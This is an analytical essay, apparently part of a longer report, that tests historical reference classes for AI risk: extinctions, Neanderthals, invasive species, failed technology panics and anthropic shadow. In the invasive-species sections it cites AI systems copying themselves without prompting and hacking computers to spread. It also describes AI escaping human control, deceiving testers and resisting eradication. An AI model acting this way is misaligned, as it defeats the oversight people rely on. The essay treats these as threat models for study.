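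The loss also happened while the total weight of large land mammals was growing. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* discusses a published comparison in which these mammals, including people and livestock, now weigh about 4.5 times as much as before the extinctions, though the earlier weight is very uncertain. Barnosky attributes the recent growth to fossil fuels, which no other animal was using. Nearly all of the gain went to humans and their livestock. If advanced AI makes the economy much larger, people might not share in the growth or keep what they had.

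Freitas-Groff also includes a 69.1% average decline in wildlife populations since 1970, which does not belong in a list of resource shares. The figure comes from the Living Planet Index, which averages the percentage changes in thousands of animal populations without weighting them by size. Suppose a reserve has ten rhinos and 10,000 deer, and poachers kill nine of the rhinos. The rhino population falls to 10% of its former size, while the deer population stays at 100%. The index uses a geometric mean, here the square root of 0.1 × 1, or about 0.32, so the average decline is 68%. But the reserve has lost only nine of its 10,010 animals and none of its land.

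### Dividing by the other apes

Humans may be a misleading example of a clever species, since other clever species have done far less harm. Chimpanzees and orangutans use tools and have large frontal lobes, but Freitas-Groff knows of no extinction that either caused. He therefore divides the human figures by the number of similar species. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, so the 50% extinction rate for large animals becomes 6.25%. Dividing by about 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. For genera, the human figure is 67%, which becomes 16.8% when divided by the four great ape genera and 0.93% when divided by the 72 primate genera. He adjusts the shares of resources in the same way.

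The 6.25% is the average of one species at 50% and seven at zero, so it doesn't describe any actual species. Using it as a prior for advanced AI amounts to giving a one-in-eight chance that AI will resemble humans in whatever made them so destructive, and a seven-in-eight chance that it will be as harmless as the other great apes. A forecaster who put the chance of resembling humans at 90% would get 45%. She should choose this chance by thinking about AI, because the number of ape species is almost no evidence about it. For example, when zoologists recognised a third species of orangutan in 2017, the number of great apes rose from seven to eight, which would have lowered the prior from 7.1% to 6.25%.

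Whether the other apes belong in the denominator depends on which human trait matters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) objects to the gorilla argument by noting that chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but never controlled what became of them. Greater intelligence was evidently not enough to give chimpanzees that control. If all we know about AI is that it will be more intelligent than people, then chimpanzees are a relevant case in which the more intelligent species did not displace the other, and leaving them out would be selecting on the outcome.

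Advanced AI would be better than people at planning, persuasion and research, which chimpanzees can barely do or cannot do at all. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of our power must therefore come from knowledge and technology that people accumulate and pass on, and AI systems that learn from human writing start with much of that knowledge. So the apes seem a poor analogy for advanced AI, and the other primates a much worse one.

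A sceptic could also use the mice to argue that humans may have displaced other animals so easily because humans could plan, talk and invent, while the animals could do little of this. People facing advanced AI would have these abilities, so they could recognise the danger, discuss it and organise against it, which mammoths never could. Perhaps there was only one such threshold and we have already crossed it. A cleverer machine would then have an advantage over us, but a much smaller one than we had over mammoths.

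Extinct human species are better evidence than living apes, but Freitas-Groff leaves them out because he counts only species alive today. Barnosky reports that earlier species of *Homo* made tools and hunted, yet lived alongside large animals in Eurasia for at least 400,000 years without causing significant extinctions. If he is right, these species are much stronger examples than orangutans of capable species doing little harm. Svenning and colleagues suspect that some earlier human relatives did cause extinctions, which would weaken that conclusion.

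### Neanderthals and other humans

*Homo sapiens* may also have displaced other human species. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading across Europe. They made complex tools, controlled fire and hunted some of the same animals as our ancestors, so the two species competed for resources more directly than humans and elephants did. People and AI systems might also compete directly, for electricity, land and paid work.

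The rate of displacement depends on which species we count. Scientists have named roughly 18 species of *Homo*, and Neanderthals are the clearest candidate for one that ours displaced, which suggests a rate of one in 18, or about 6%. However, many of these species died out before *Homo sapiens* existed, so we could not have displaced them. Around 60,000 years ago there were at least three other kinds of human: Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and a very small species on the Indonesian island of Flores. None survives as a separate population, so the rate of disappearance among these three is 100%. We do not know how many of them our ancestors displaced, or even whether our ancestors met the people of Flores.

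Interbreeding complicates the Neanderthal case. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so the two groups had children together, and some of those children have living descendants. A small share of DNA does not by itself show that *Homo sapiens* drove the Neanderthals out. If 5,000 Neanderthals had joined a population of 245,000 *Homo sapiens* and everyone had mixed freely, the combined group's descendants would also have had about 2% Neanderthal DNA, even without any fighting.

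The timing of the mixing fits replacement better, at least in Europe. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) used ancient and modern genomes to date nearly all of the surviving Neanderthal DNA to one long period of contact between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. People in East Asia carry at least as much of it as Europeans do, so most of the mixing probably happened before their ancestors separated. The last Neanderthals of Europe seem to have contributed very little DNA to later Europeans, though some had children with the newcomers. A man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back, but his population left few if any living descendants.

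Neanderthals may also have been close to extinction anyway. They lived in small, scattered groups, and Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) showed with population models that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck could have been enough to drive them extinct without any competition. If that happened, *Homo sapiens* moved into land that was already empty and took over nobody's resources. Our species also did not prevail every time it met Neanderthals. Early *Homo sapiens* reached what is now Israel by about 120,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lived there later. Our ancestors took tens of thousands of years to acquire any advantage they eventually had.

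The Neanderthal case weakens the sceptic's suggestion that planning and language would be enough to protect the weaker side, since Neanderthals could certainly plan, could probably talk, and still disappeared. It does not settle whether intelligence on both sides offers any protection. Any comfort from the fact that Neanderthals interbred with modern humans would not apply to us, because humans cannot interbreed with software.

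### Protected land and recovering species

Humans could have destroyed far more species than they have. According to the United Nations' *Protected Planet Report 2024*, they have set aside about 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of its oceans as protected or conserved areas. Many of these areas still allow some farming, fishing or logging. People have also brought back animals they had nearly wiped out. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800%, and its beavers and bison each by more than 16,000%.

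These percentages are large partly because so few animals were left. An increase of 16,000% turns 100 bison into 16,100. Hunters had killed the last wild European bison by the 1920s, and every one alive today descends from a few captive animals. Svenning and colleagues link recovery to greater tolerance of wildlife and note that recoveries are most common in rich regions, which can more easily give up some pasture. Elsewhere many large animals are still declining, and about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are threatened with extinction.

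The mountain gorillas of the Virunga range, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, numbered about 250 in the early 1980s. After decades of work by rangers and vets, there were about 600 in 2016. This is good evidence that a stronger species sometimes protects a weaker one. It also fits Bostrom's argument, because people still decided whether the gorillas would recover, just as they had decided how much forest to leave them.

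Conservation has saved some species while leaving most of their former land in human hands, so restraint of this kind should lower an estimate of extinction more than an estimate of resource takeover. Even the estimate of extinction should fall only if advanced AI would have some reason to be restrained. People protect gorillas mainly because they care about them or earn money from visitors who come to see them, and the trackers and vets cost little compared with what humans gain from the rest of the continent.

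People may be able to give AI such a reason. Carlsmith thinks this difference between us and the chimpanzees matters more than the one he draws from the mice. Chimpanzees did not deliberately steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them. He leaves open whether this control will be enough to get the results people want.

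## Invasive species

Many invasive species have displaced their neighbours without being cleverer than them, whereas chimpanzees never displaced mice despite being cleverer. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. It climbs trees at night to eat birds and eggs, and Guam's birds had no defence against it because they had evolved without a predator like it. The snake drove the Guam flycatcher extinct and wiped out or severely reduced many of the island's other birds.

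Some people who worry about AI prefer to compare it to an invasive species rather than to conquistadors or early humans, because this comparison assumes less. A newcomer only has to bring something the existing system cannot resist, and to reproduce. Freitas-Groff includes invasive mammals among his newly capable species because they meet the first condition, and he thinks stories about AI risk often treat AI as something like an invasive species. An AI system is a set of files that any sufficiently powerful computer can run, so it could multiply much faster than an invasive snake.

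### Selection without a plan

The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) describes an early version of the idea, in which simple algorithms go rogue, spread through the internet and take up more and more of its space and energy. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks gives a reason to expect something similar. He argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, including software, and usually favours species that are selfish towards other species. For example, if a thousand firms each try several AI assistants and keep the one they find hardest to do without, assistants that make their owners dependent on them will become common, even if nobody planned it.

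"Selfish" here describes an effect and doesn't require a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, gives the example of AI systems that reduce human control by helping people build more intelligent but less understandable AI systems.

In the 2026 article *Evolvable AI*, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens in the open without anyone controlling it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, rabies manipulates the mammals it infects despite having no intelligence, so an AI system might do great harm long before it matched human intelligence. The summary also concludes that, because people and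 AI systems draw on the same resources, an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. TechRadar compared evolving AI to an invasive species in its headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*.

Most alien species that settle in a new place have caused no documented harm, so the record of invasions does not support a claim as strong as "sooner or later."

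### From transport to harm

*Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), a report for the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, divides an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Parakeets, for example, may travel to Seville in cages, escape, breed in the parks and spread to other towns. The report uses "invasive" only for alien species that also do harm, as the parakeets do when they drive bats from their roosts in tree holes.

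Today's AI systems differ most clearly from invaders in establishment, which means forming a population that lasts without people's help. Wheat covers more land than any weed, but it would disappear from most fields within a few years if farmers stopped sowing it. Similarly, commercial AI systems are widespread because companies keep paying for their chips and electricity. To count as established, an AI system would have to obtain computing power and keep running after people stopped supporting it.

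AI systems already have some of the necessary abilities. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. This resembles an animal getting out of its cage, but a copy on a hacked computer is established only if it can survive the owner's attempts to remove it.

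### The tens rule and its tests

The best-known estimate of how often invasions succeed is the tens rule, which Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in *The varying success of invaders* (1996), based mainly on British records. Under this rule, about one in ten imported species gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten established species becomes a pest. "One in ten" here means anything from 5% to 20%. Most later writers start with species already in the wild, 1% of which would become pests under the rule.

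The rule had exceptions from the start. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* notes that it did not fit species released to control weeds, 61% of which became established, partly because people released them in large numbers. The rule also failed badly for vertebrates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) found that about half of the vertebrates introduced from one continent to the other became established, and about half of those spread. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) then found that mammals and birds both far exceeded the rule worldwide. Resilience Alliance's *Mammals better invaders than birds* gives Jeschke's figures for mammals as 79% and 63%.

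Plants and invertebrates also seem to invade successfully more often than the tens rule predicts. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that Jeschke and Petr Pyšek found no empirical support for the rule and suggested a success rate of 25% at each step of an invasion for these groups.

| Estimate | Establish themselves | Share of those that become invasive | Invasive species per 1,000 introduced |
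|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Plants and invertebrates (Jeschke and Pyšek) | 25% | 25% | About 63 |
| Vertebrates between Europe and North America (Jeschke and Strayer) | 50% | 50% | 250 |
| Mammals worldwide (Jeschke) | 79% | 63% | About 498 |

The last column mixes two meanings of "invasive". Williamson and Fitter counted pests, while Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, whether or not they did harm. Roy and colleagues find documented harm from only 14% of established alien vertebrates. If half of 1,000 introduced vertebrates establish themselves and 14% of those do harm, 70 species are harmful. This is probably too low, since many of the species have not been studied closely, but it is much closer than 250 to the number a forecaster needs.

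Failed introductions often go unrecorded, which makes the recorded success rates too high. Lists of famous conquests have the same problem. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that in most cases we know nothing about unsuccessful introductions.

The measured rates are too low because some species live in a new country for decades before they spread. According to *Quantifying levels of biological invasion*, 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species count as invasive, or about 10%, and researchers expect another 5,907 to become weeds. If they are right, the share will eventually be 33%.

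Cary Institute's *Undesirable expatriates* quotes Jeschke's complaint that risk assessments for animals rely on a 1% figure that comes from plants. It is unclear whether AI is more like a plant or a mammal. But people often choose which mammals to release because they expect them to survive, and developers likewise design AI systems to work well where customers will use them. Mammals' higher rates of establishment therefore seem the closer comparison, though this similarity is little evidence about harm.

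### Extinctions on islands and continents

Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide and find evidence of harm for more than 3,500 of them, or about 9.5%. The share is 6% for plants, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates. The overall share covers only the step from establishment to harm and leaves out species that failed to establish themselves, so it is weaker support for the tens rule than it appears.

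They also report that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only known cause of 16%. These are shares of extinctions, so using them to forecast how likely an invader is to drive something extinct would be selecting on the outcome. Roy and colleagues find that at least 218 invasive species, about one in 170 of the established alien species, have wiped out a native species somewhere, even if only locally.

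Freitas-Groff's estimate comes from data on birds. Tim Blackburn and colleagues, in *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (2004), compared 220 islands and found that birds were more likely to have died out where more species of predatory mammal had settled since Europeans arrived. Freitas-Groff uses their data to estimate that each predatory mammal species introduced adds about 0.6% to a given bird species' risk of extinction, and that each plant-eating species adds nothing. The risk to a given species is the relevant figure because humanity is one species.

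Predators probably vary widely around this average, which covers only those that established themselves. When Freitas-Groff assumes that AI moves at a biological pace, he also spreads the deaths evenly over 200 years, which would give a figure of only about 0.03% for the first decade. But Blackburn and colleagues found that the share of surviving birds under threat today was unrelated to the number of predators, which suggested to them that the most vulnerable species had already died out. The danger may therefore have been concentrated in the early years rather than spread evenly.

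The figure of zero for plant-eaters is reassuring about extinction but not about resource takeover, because the bird figures do not measure the loss of resources. Goats that strip an island's vegetation take food from its tortoises without attacking them. An AI system that used up electricity and land would be more like the goats than like a cat hunting birds.

They also come entirely from islands, where the damage is worst. About 90% of the global extinctions that Roy and colleagues attribute mainly to invasive species happened on islands. Local extinctions make up 9% of the documented harms on islands and 4% on mainlands. Alien plants outnumber native ones on more than a quarter of islands. Island species often have small populations, nowhere to retreat to and no experience of similar enemies. The result still depends on the place. A jellyfish-like animal called the sea walnut helped to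 destroy the Black Sea's anchovy stocks, but caused no similar collapse in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

People have no experience of advanced AI, much as island birds had none of introduced predators, and they have no second planet to retreat to. But they are numerous and widespread, like mainland species, and can invent new defences within months. An average across continents may therefore be a better starting point for estimating extinction risk than Blackburn's islands, though the mainland comparison is weaker than it first seems because shared networks connect people.

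Novelty may also explain less of invaders' success than people who favour this class suppose. Jason Fridley and Dov Sax tested the idea that some regions produce better competitors (Brown University, 2014). They roughly estimated how intense competition had been in each region from the number and age of its evolutionary lineages. Plants from more diverse regions were more likely to become invasive in eastern North America, the Czech Republic and New Zealand. If competitive strength matters as well as novelty, the average invader is too mild a comparison for advanced AI, which would be both new and more capable.

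### A hundred releases

Even if each introduction is unlikely to cause harm, many introductions can make at least one harmful invasion likely. If each of 100 independent introductions has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each has a 25% chance, the chance of at least one harmful invasion reaches about 94% after only ten introductions.

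Propagule pressure is the number of times a species is released and the number of individuals in each release. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) found that the two strongest predictors of success for vertebrates were propagule pressure and a close association with people, like that of pets, livestock and rats. Small releases can also succeed. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* mentions an insect introduced to control broom, a shrub. A single female founded a population that lasted at least three years.

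The 63% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, but the tens rule is a rate across species. Suppose one species in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 always fail. Releasing 100 species picked at random gives about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, while releasing one randomly chosen species 100 times gives a 1% chance, because every release has the same result.

Copies of an AI model are much more like the repeated species. They share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so a million copies amount to far fewer than a million independent trials. But each copy gets different instructions, tools and security, so one may find an opening that the others never meet. New models add some independence, although developers train them with similar methods on similar data.

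Dependence between AI copies makes it less likely that any will escape, but more likely that many will if one does. Rats on one island cannot teach rats on another how to avoid a trap, but TechRadar notes that digital systems could share a learned behaviour across their whole population at once, so a way past human controls might work everywhere within hours.

### Domestication and eradication

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI systems are more like farm animals than invasive species. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he accepts that evolution can produce selfish AI, but says whether it does depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In an earlier paper, he and Simon Friederich argued that developers and customers choose which AI systems to keep and may select for obedience, much as breeders selected for docile cattle. They agreed with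 Hendrycks that systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge. Breeders could make cows give more milk without making them better at escaping, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may also help a system deceive people and escape. As systems become more complex, testers have to judge them by their behaviour, so they can miss rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet a million uses by customers would produce about 100.

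Boudry seems right about how developers produce AI today, but domestication did not stop cats, goats, pigs and rabbits from becoming some of the most destructive invaders. Jeschke and Strayer found that animals associated with people were better invaders even after allowing for how often people released them. Many of these animals survived without their owners because they could find their own food. An escaped AI system would need computers, which people can switch off more easily than they can remove an animal's food supply.

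Roy and colleagues report that 88% of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands over the past century succeeded, with particular success against vertebrates. The rate is high partly because conservationists choose islands where they expect to succeed. Most attempts in the sea and connected waters have failed, and large mainland eradications are often impractical. An AI system that has copied itself across the internet would be harder to remove than one confined to a single data centre, much as a species loose in the sea is harder to remove than one on a small island. Defenders would have to find every working copy, because a single one could start the spread again.

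Rats also cannot learn about a poisoning campaign in advance or persuade the islanders to cancel it. Advanced AI might do both, so the 88% is a poor guide to our chances of removing it. Partial control can make later control harder even when the target cannot plan, as when antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues therefore want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

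Roy and colleagues consider prevention the most cost-effective defence against invasive species. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a similar approach for AI. They would assess whether a system and the software around it have become capable enough of evolving to need special controls. Governments have been slow to adopt such measures for plants and animals, even after centuries of damage. Roy and colleagues found that 83% of countries still have no national law specifically on invasive species.

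## The record of failed technology panics

Advanced AI is clearly a technology, so many people who doubt that it is dangerous compare it to earlier technologies that frightened the public and then did little harm. A forecaster who uses conquests, extinctions or invasions instead has to argue that AI resembles a conquistador, an early human or an invasive snake. Even Freitas-Groff, who gives the most weight to newly capable species, says that past inventions are perhaps the class that AI most obviously fits.

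The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and that the fear of AI is the latest one. He granted that many of these technologies had bad effects too. In a blunter version published by the Genetic Literacy Project, the writers say that "the tech apocalypse never arrives" and describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which alarm about an invention rises, fades as people get used to it, and then moves to a newer one.

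The argument doesn't depend on past fears having been foolish. People who foresee a disaster usually reason from what the technology could do. They can't list all the ways parents, engineers, courts and rival firms will respond, because most of those responses don't exist yet. Kahneman's textbook team left out obstacles that nobody could foresee, and people who predict disaster may leave out remedies in the same way. If people have predicted disaster dozens of times and society has adapted every time, the next prediction deserves a low prior, however convincing its details.

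### Radio, comic books and television

Americans owned about 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes the alarm that followed. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to alcoholics, and found that the heaviest listeners and viewers were more nervous, slept and ate worse, and were in poorer health. These fears have almost disappeared, and many parents today would be glad if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

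In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to many children's maladjustment, and politicians worried about juvenile delinquency took up his claim. His work helped bring in legal restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem. A US task force later named violence on television as a major contributor to violence in American society, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. After that, people blamed teenage aggression on video games, YouTube and song lyrics.

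Orben argues that these episodes follow a cycle in which the public becomes worried, politicians ask scientists for answers, and scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they finish, a new technology arrives and the worry moves to it. She says that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases. So the record shows that fears fade, but not that they were false. Parents, for example, stopped asking whether radio dramas harmed children's sleep without needing proof that the dramas did no such harm.

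In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) uses "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He thinks society handles the real problems that new technologies cause better through education, experiment and gradual adjustment than through rules made in advance. *Technopanics & the Precautionary Principle*, a collection of posts from Technology Liberation Front, a blog Thierer writes for, includes a post on the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in work on giant AI systems.

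Gradual adjustment works when the first mistakes are small and people can undo them. A family that finds a game too violent can take it away, and a country that finds its film ratings too lax can tighten them. Resource takeover is by definition lasting, so people might not get a second try. Orben cites David Collingridge's related worry that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, people depend on it so much that controlling it has become slow and expensive.

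Thierer's definition also limits which alarms can appear in the record. He says the device most crucial to all technopanics is threat inflation, which means creating more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. An alarm that turns out to be right does not fit this description, so a list of technopanics will contain only failures. This is selection on the outcome again, this time through the definition of "panic."

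### From a clean record to a probability

Suppose people have reasonably feared that each of ten technologies might cause human extinction, and none has. The observed extinction rate is 0%, but this does not prove that the eleventh such technology is safe. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method to account for this.

He starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which spreads belief symmetrically over every possible rate of disaster from 0% to 100%, with extra weight near both ends. It suits someone who knows almost nothing except that such technologies might nearly always be safe or nearly always be fatal. Using it is like adding half a disaster and half a safe outcome to the record before counting. After *n* technologies and no disasters, the record holds half a disaster in *n* + 1 cases, so the mean risk for the next technology is 0.5/(*n* + 1). For ten technologies, this is 0.5/11,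 or about 4.5%.

A second calculation finds how high the risk would have to be to make a clean record very surprising. If each technology independently has a probability *r* of causing extinction, the chance that none of the ten does is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. This falls to 1% when *r* is about 37%, so someone who believes the risk is that high must also believe that humanity had one-in-a-hundred luck. Freitas-Groff calls 37% the 99th percentile, but the 99th percentile of the distribution from the first calculation is about 28%. The 37% figure is a rough upper bound on the risk and shouldn't be used as an estimate of it.

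He counts the technologies in three ways, and the numbers of cases in the table follow from his results.

| What Freitas-Groff counts | Number of cases | Mean risk within ten years | Risk that leaves a 1% chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Single threatening inventions | About 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Past inventions that would have seemed threatening, judging by the share of today's emerging technologies that do | About 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

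Every row uses the same history, but the mean risk varies by a factor of more than ten. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile could count as three inventions or as one category, nuclear weapons. Counting them separately adds two safe cases to the record and lowers the estimated risk, even though the events are the same. The count of colonised countries had the same problem, because it depended on how borders were drawn.

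Adding technologies that could never have killed everyone lowers the estimated risk further. If 90 panics about comics, novels and dance music are added to the original ten, the mean risk falls from 4.5% to 0.5%. But humanity would have survived even if comics had harmed every child in America in the way Wertham described, so the failure of that panic is no evidence about extinction risk.

The starting distribution also matters when there are so few cases. A forecaster who starts by treating all rates as equally likely gets a mean risk of 1/12, or 8.3%, after ten safe technologies, almost double the earlier figure. Freitas-Groff thinks his own extinction figures are probably too high and might serve as an upper bound, because they start from an even chance of disaster and ignore everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

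### Alarms that proved right

In October 1924, five men died after working with a lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers called the product "loony gas" and New York City banned it. A federal committee decided in 1926 that there were no good grounds for prohibiting it. Leaded petrol poisoned children for decades, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Yet someone compiling a list of failed technology panics in 1935 could reasonably have included it.

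Asbestos took even longer. A British factory inspector warned about its dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, asbestos has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in the fibres. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) includes asbestos among its cases and concludes that people in charge clearly ignored many early warnings and even some "loud and late" ones. A second volume in 2013 added leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and the insecticide DDT.

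The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. They were right as well, but governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. A forecaster has to decide whether to count this as a disaster or as a disaster avoided. The Y2K bug, which edie mentions as a possible false alarm for later study, is even harder to classify. Few computers failed on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing them, so the low number of failures does not show that the warnings were wrong. A good outcome is a poor reason to ignore later warnings if it happened because people acted on an earlier one.

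Adding asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs to the ten safe technologies raises the estimated chance of grave harm but lowers the estimates for extinction and resource takeover. Three of the 13 technologies caused grave harm of some kind, so the same method gives a mean of 3.5/14, or 25%. None caused extinction, so the mean for extinction falls from 4.5% to 3.6%. The estimate for resource takeover falls in the same way, because none caused that either. These cases are strong evidence that alarm about a technology is sometimes justified, but they are little help in estimating the chance of the particular outcomes that people fear from advanced AI.

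### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The agency's first volume contained only warnings that people should have heeded, so its editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary. They received none they thought suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 possible cases from books, websites and interviews, and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

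| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

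Only two of the four false alarms, over saccharin and irradiated food, were about a technology. The other two were about a maize fungus in 1971 and swine flu in 1976. After a swine flu outbreak at an army base, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine, and a few developed a rare nerve disease that doctors linked to it.

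The figure of four is low partly because the definition counts only scares that led to regulation. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism was false, and Hansen and Tickner describe the evidence against it at length, but they leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine. Public panics often end without regulation, so this rule excludes much of what Thierer and Andreessen have in mind. The Scientific Alliance, in a critique published by Cambridge Network, objects to the definition and to several verdicts of "unsettled", such as those on genetically modified crops. (It also mistakenly lists MMR among the unsettled cases.) The Scientific Alliance has a point about some of the 32. In 2024, for example, a review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

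Hansen and Tickner reached a clear verdict on 32 alarms and judged 28 of them, or 88%, to be real. If they are right about those 28, the share is still 65% when the 11 unregulated alarms are counted as false, and 37% when the 32 unsettled cases are counted as false too. Counting every unsettled case as false is surely too harsh, and the 88 cases came mostly from authors who were trying to expose false alarms. The alarms those authors dismissed include global warming, acid rain, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

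But a "real risk" in this review may be modest. The 28 include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe in normal amounts. The review helps rebut the claim that alarms are nearly always baseless, but it is much less useful for estimating how often catastrophe follows them.

A false alarm can still be reasonable. Hansen and Tickner doubt that Ford overreacted, given what scientists knew in 1976. If experts give a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people, they should expect no pandemic nine times out of ten, but preparing may still be worth the money. Even if a long list of predicted disasters never happened, every warning could therefore have been sensible.

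### Coffee and halibut

In 2024, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten replied to the argument from failed predictions after reading a thread which argued that people once feared coffee, coffee proved safe, and AI will too. He compares this to concluding that AI is a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He says that for every fear that came to nothing, one can name a danger that people worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol or the painkiller OxyContin.

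Alexander then looks for a better reading of the argument. The coffee example may be an existence proof that alarm can be mistaken, but that refutes only the few people who are completely certain that AI is dangerous. It may be meant to remind readers of many other panics, but then someone has to show that needless panic is more common than needless calm. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. Or the example may be a small piece of evidence to add to others. That would work if someone had picked it at random from all past alarms, but a person who went looking for a foolish alarm was bound to find one.

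Alexander applies the same test to an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible. But experts have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible, and he concedes that Russell's example has the same form as the coffee argument.

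Alexander's reply defeats arguments from single examples, but it is weaker against someone who counts all the cases she can find and argues only for a low starting estimate of the risk. Hansen and Tickner attempted roughly the count he asks for, though it covers only health and environmental scares, and the results do not favour the people who cite coffee. Alexander adds that we usually have much better evidence about whether something is dangerous than how some other feared thing turned out. That is true of coffee, which doctors can test on volunteers, but nobody can yet run such a test on advanced AI. Past alarms therefore deserve more weight in the case of AI than he gives them, provided the sample is fair.

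### What survivors can count

Even a complete list of past technologies could not include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to make the list. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them.

If 1,000 planets each invent ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 349 planets survive all ten. If the chance is 0.1%, about 990 survive. Historians on every surviving planet find a record of ten feared technologies and no extinctions, whether their ancestors were careful or lucky. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the record that observers cannot see.

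Philosophers disagree about how much this should change an estimate. One view is that we could only ever have found a clean record, so finding one is no evidence about the risk. The ten safe cases then drop out of the Beta calculation, and the mean returns to its starting assumption of 50%. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports the other view. If fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss, you could not have observed anything else, but you would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, survival is nearly three times as likely on the safer planets as on the dangerous ones, so survivors have some reason to think they live on a safer one. The clean record probably deserves some weight, but less than ten safe flights watched from the ground would.

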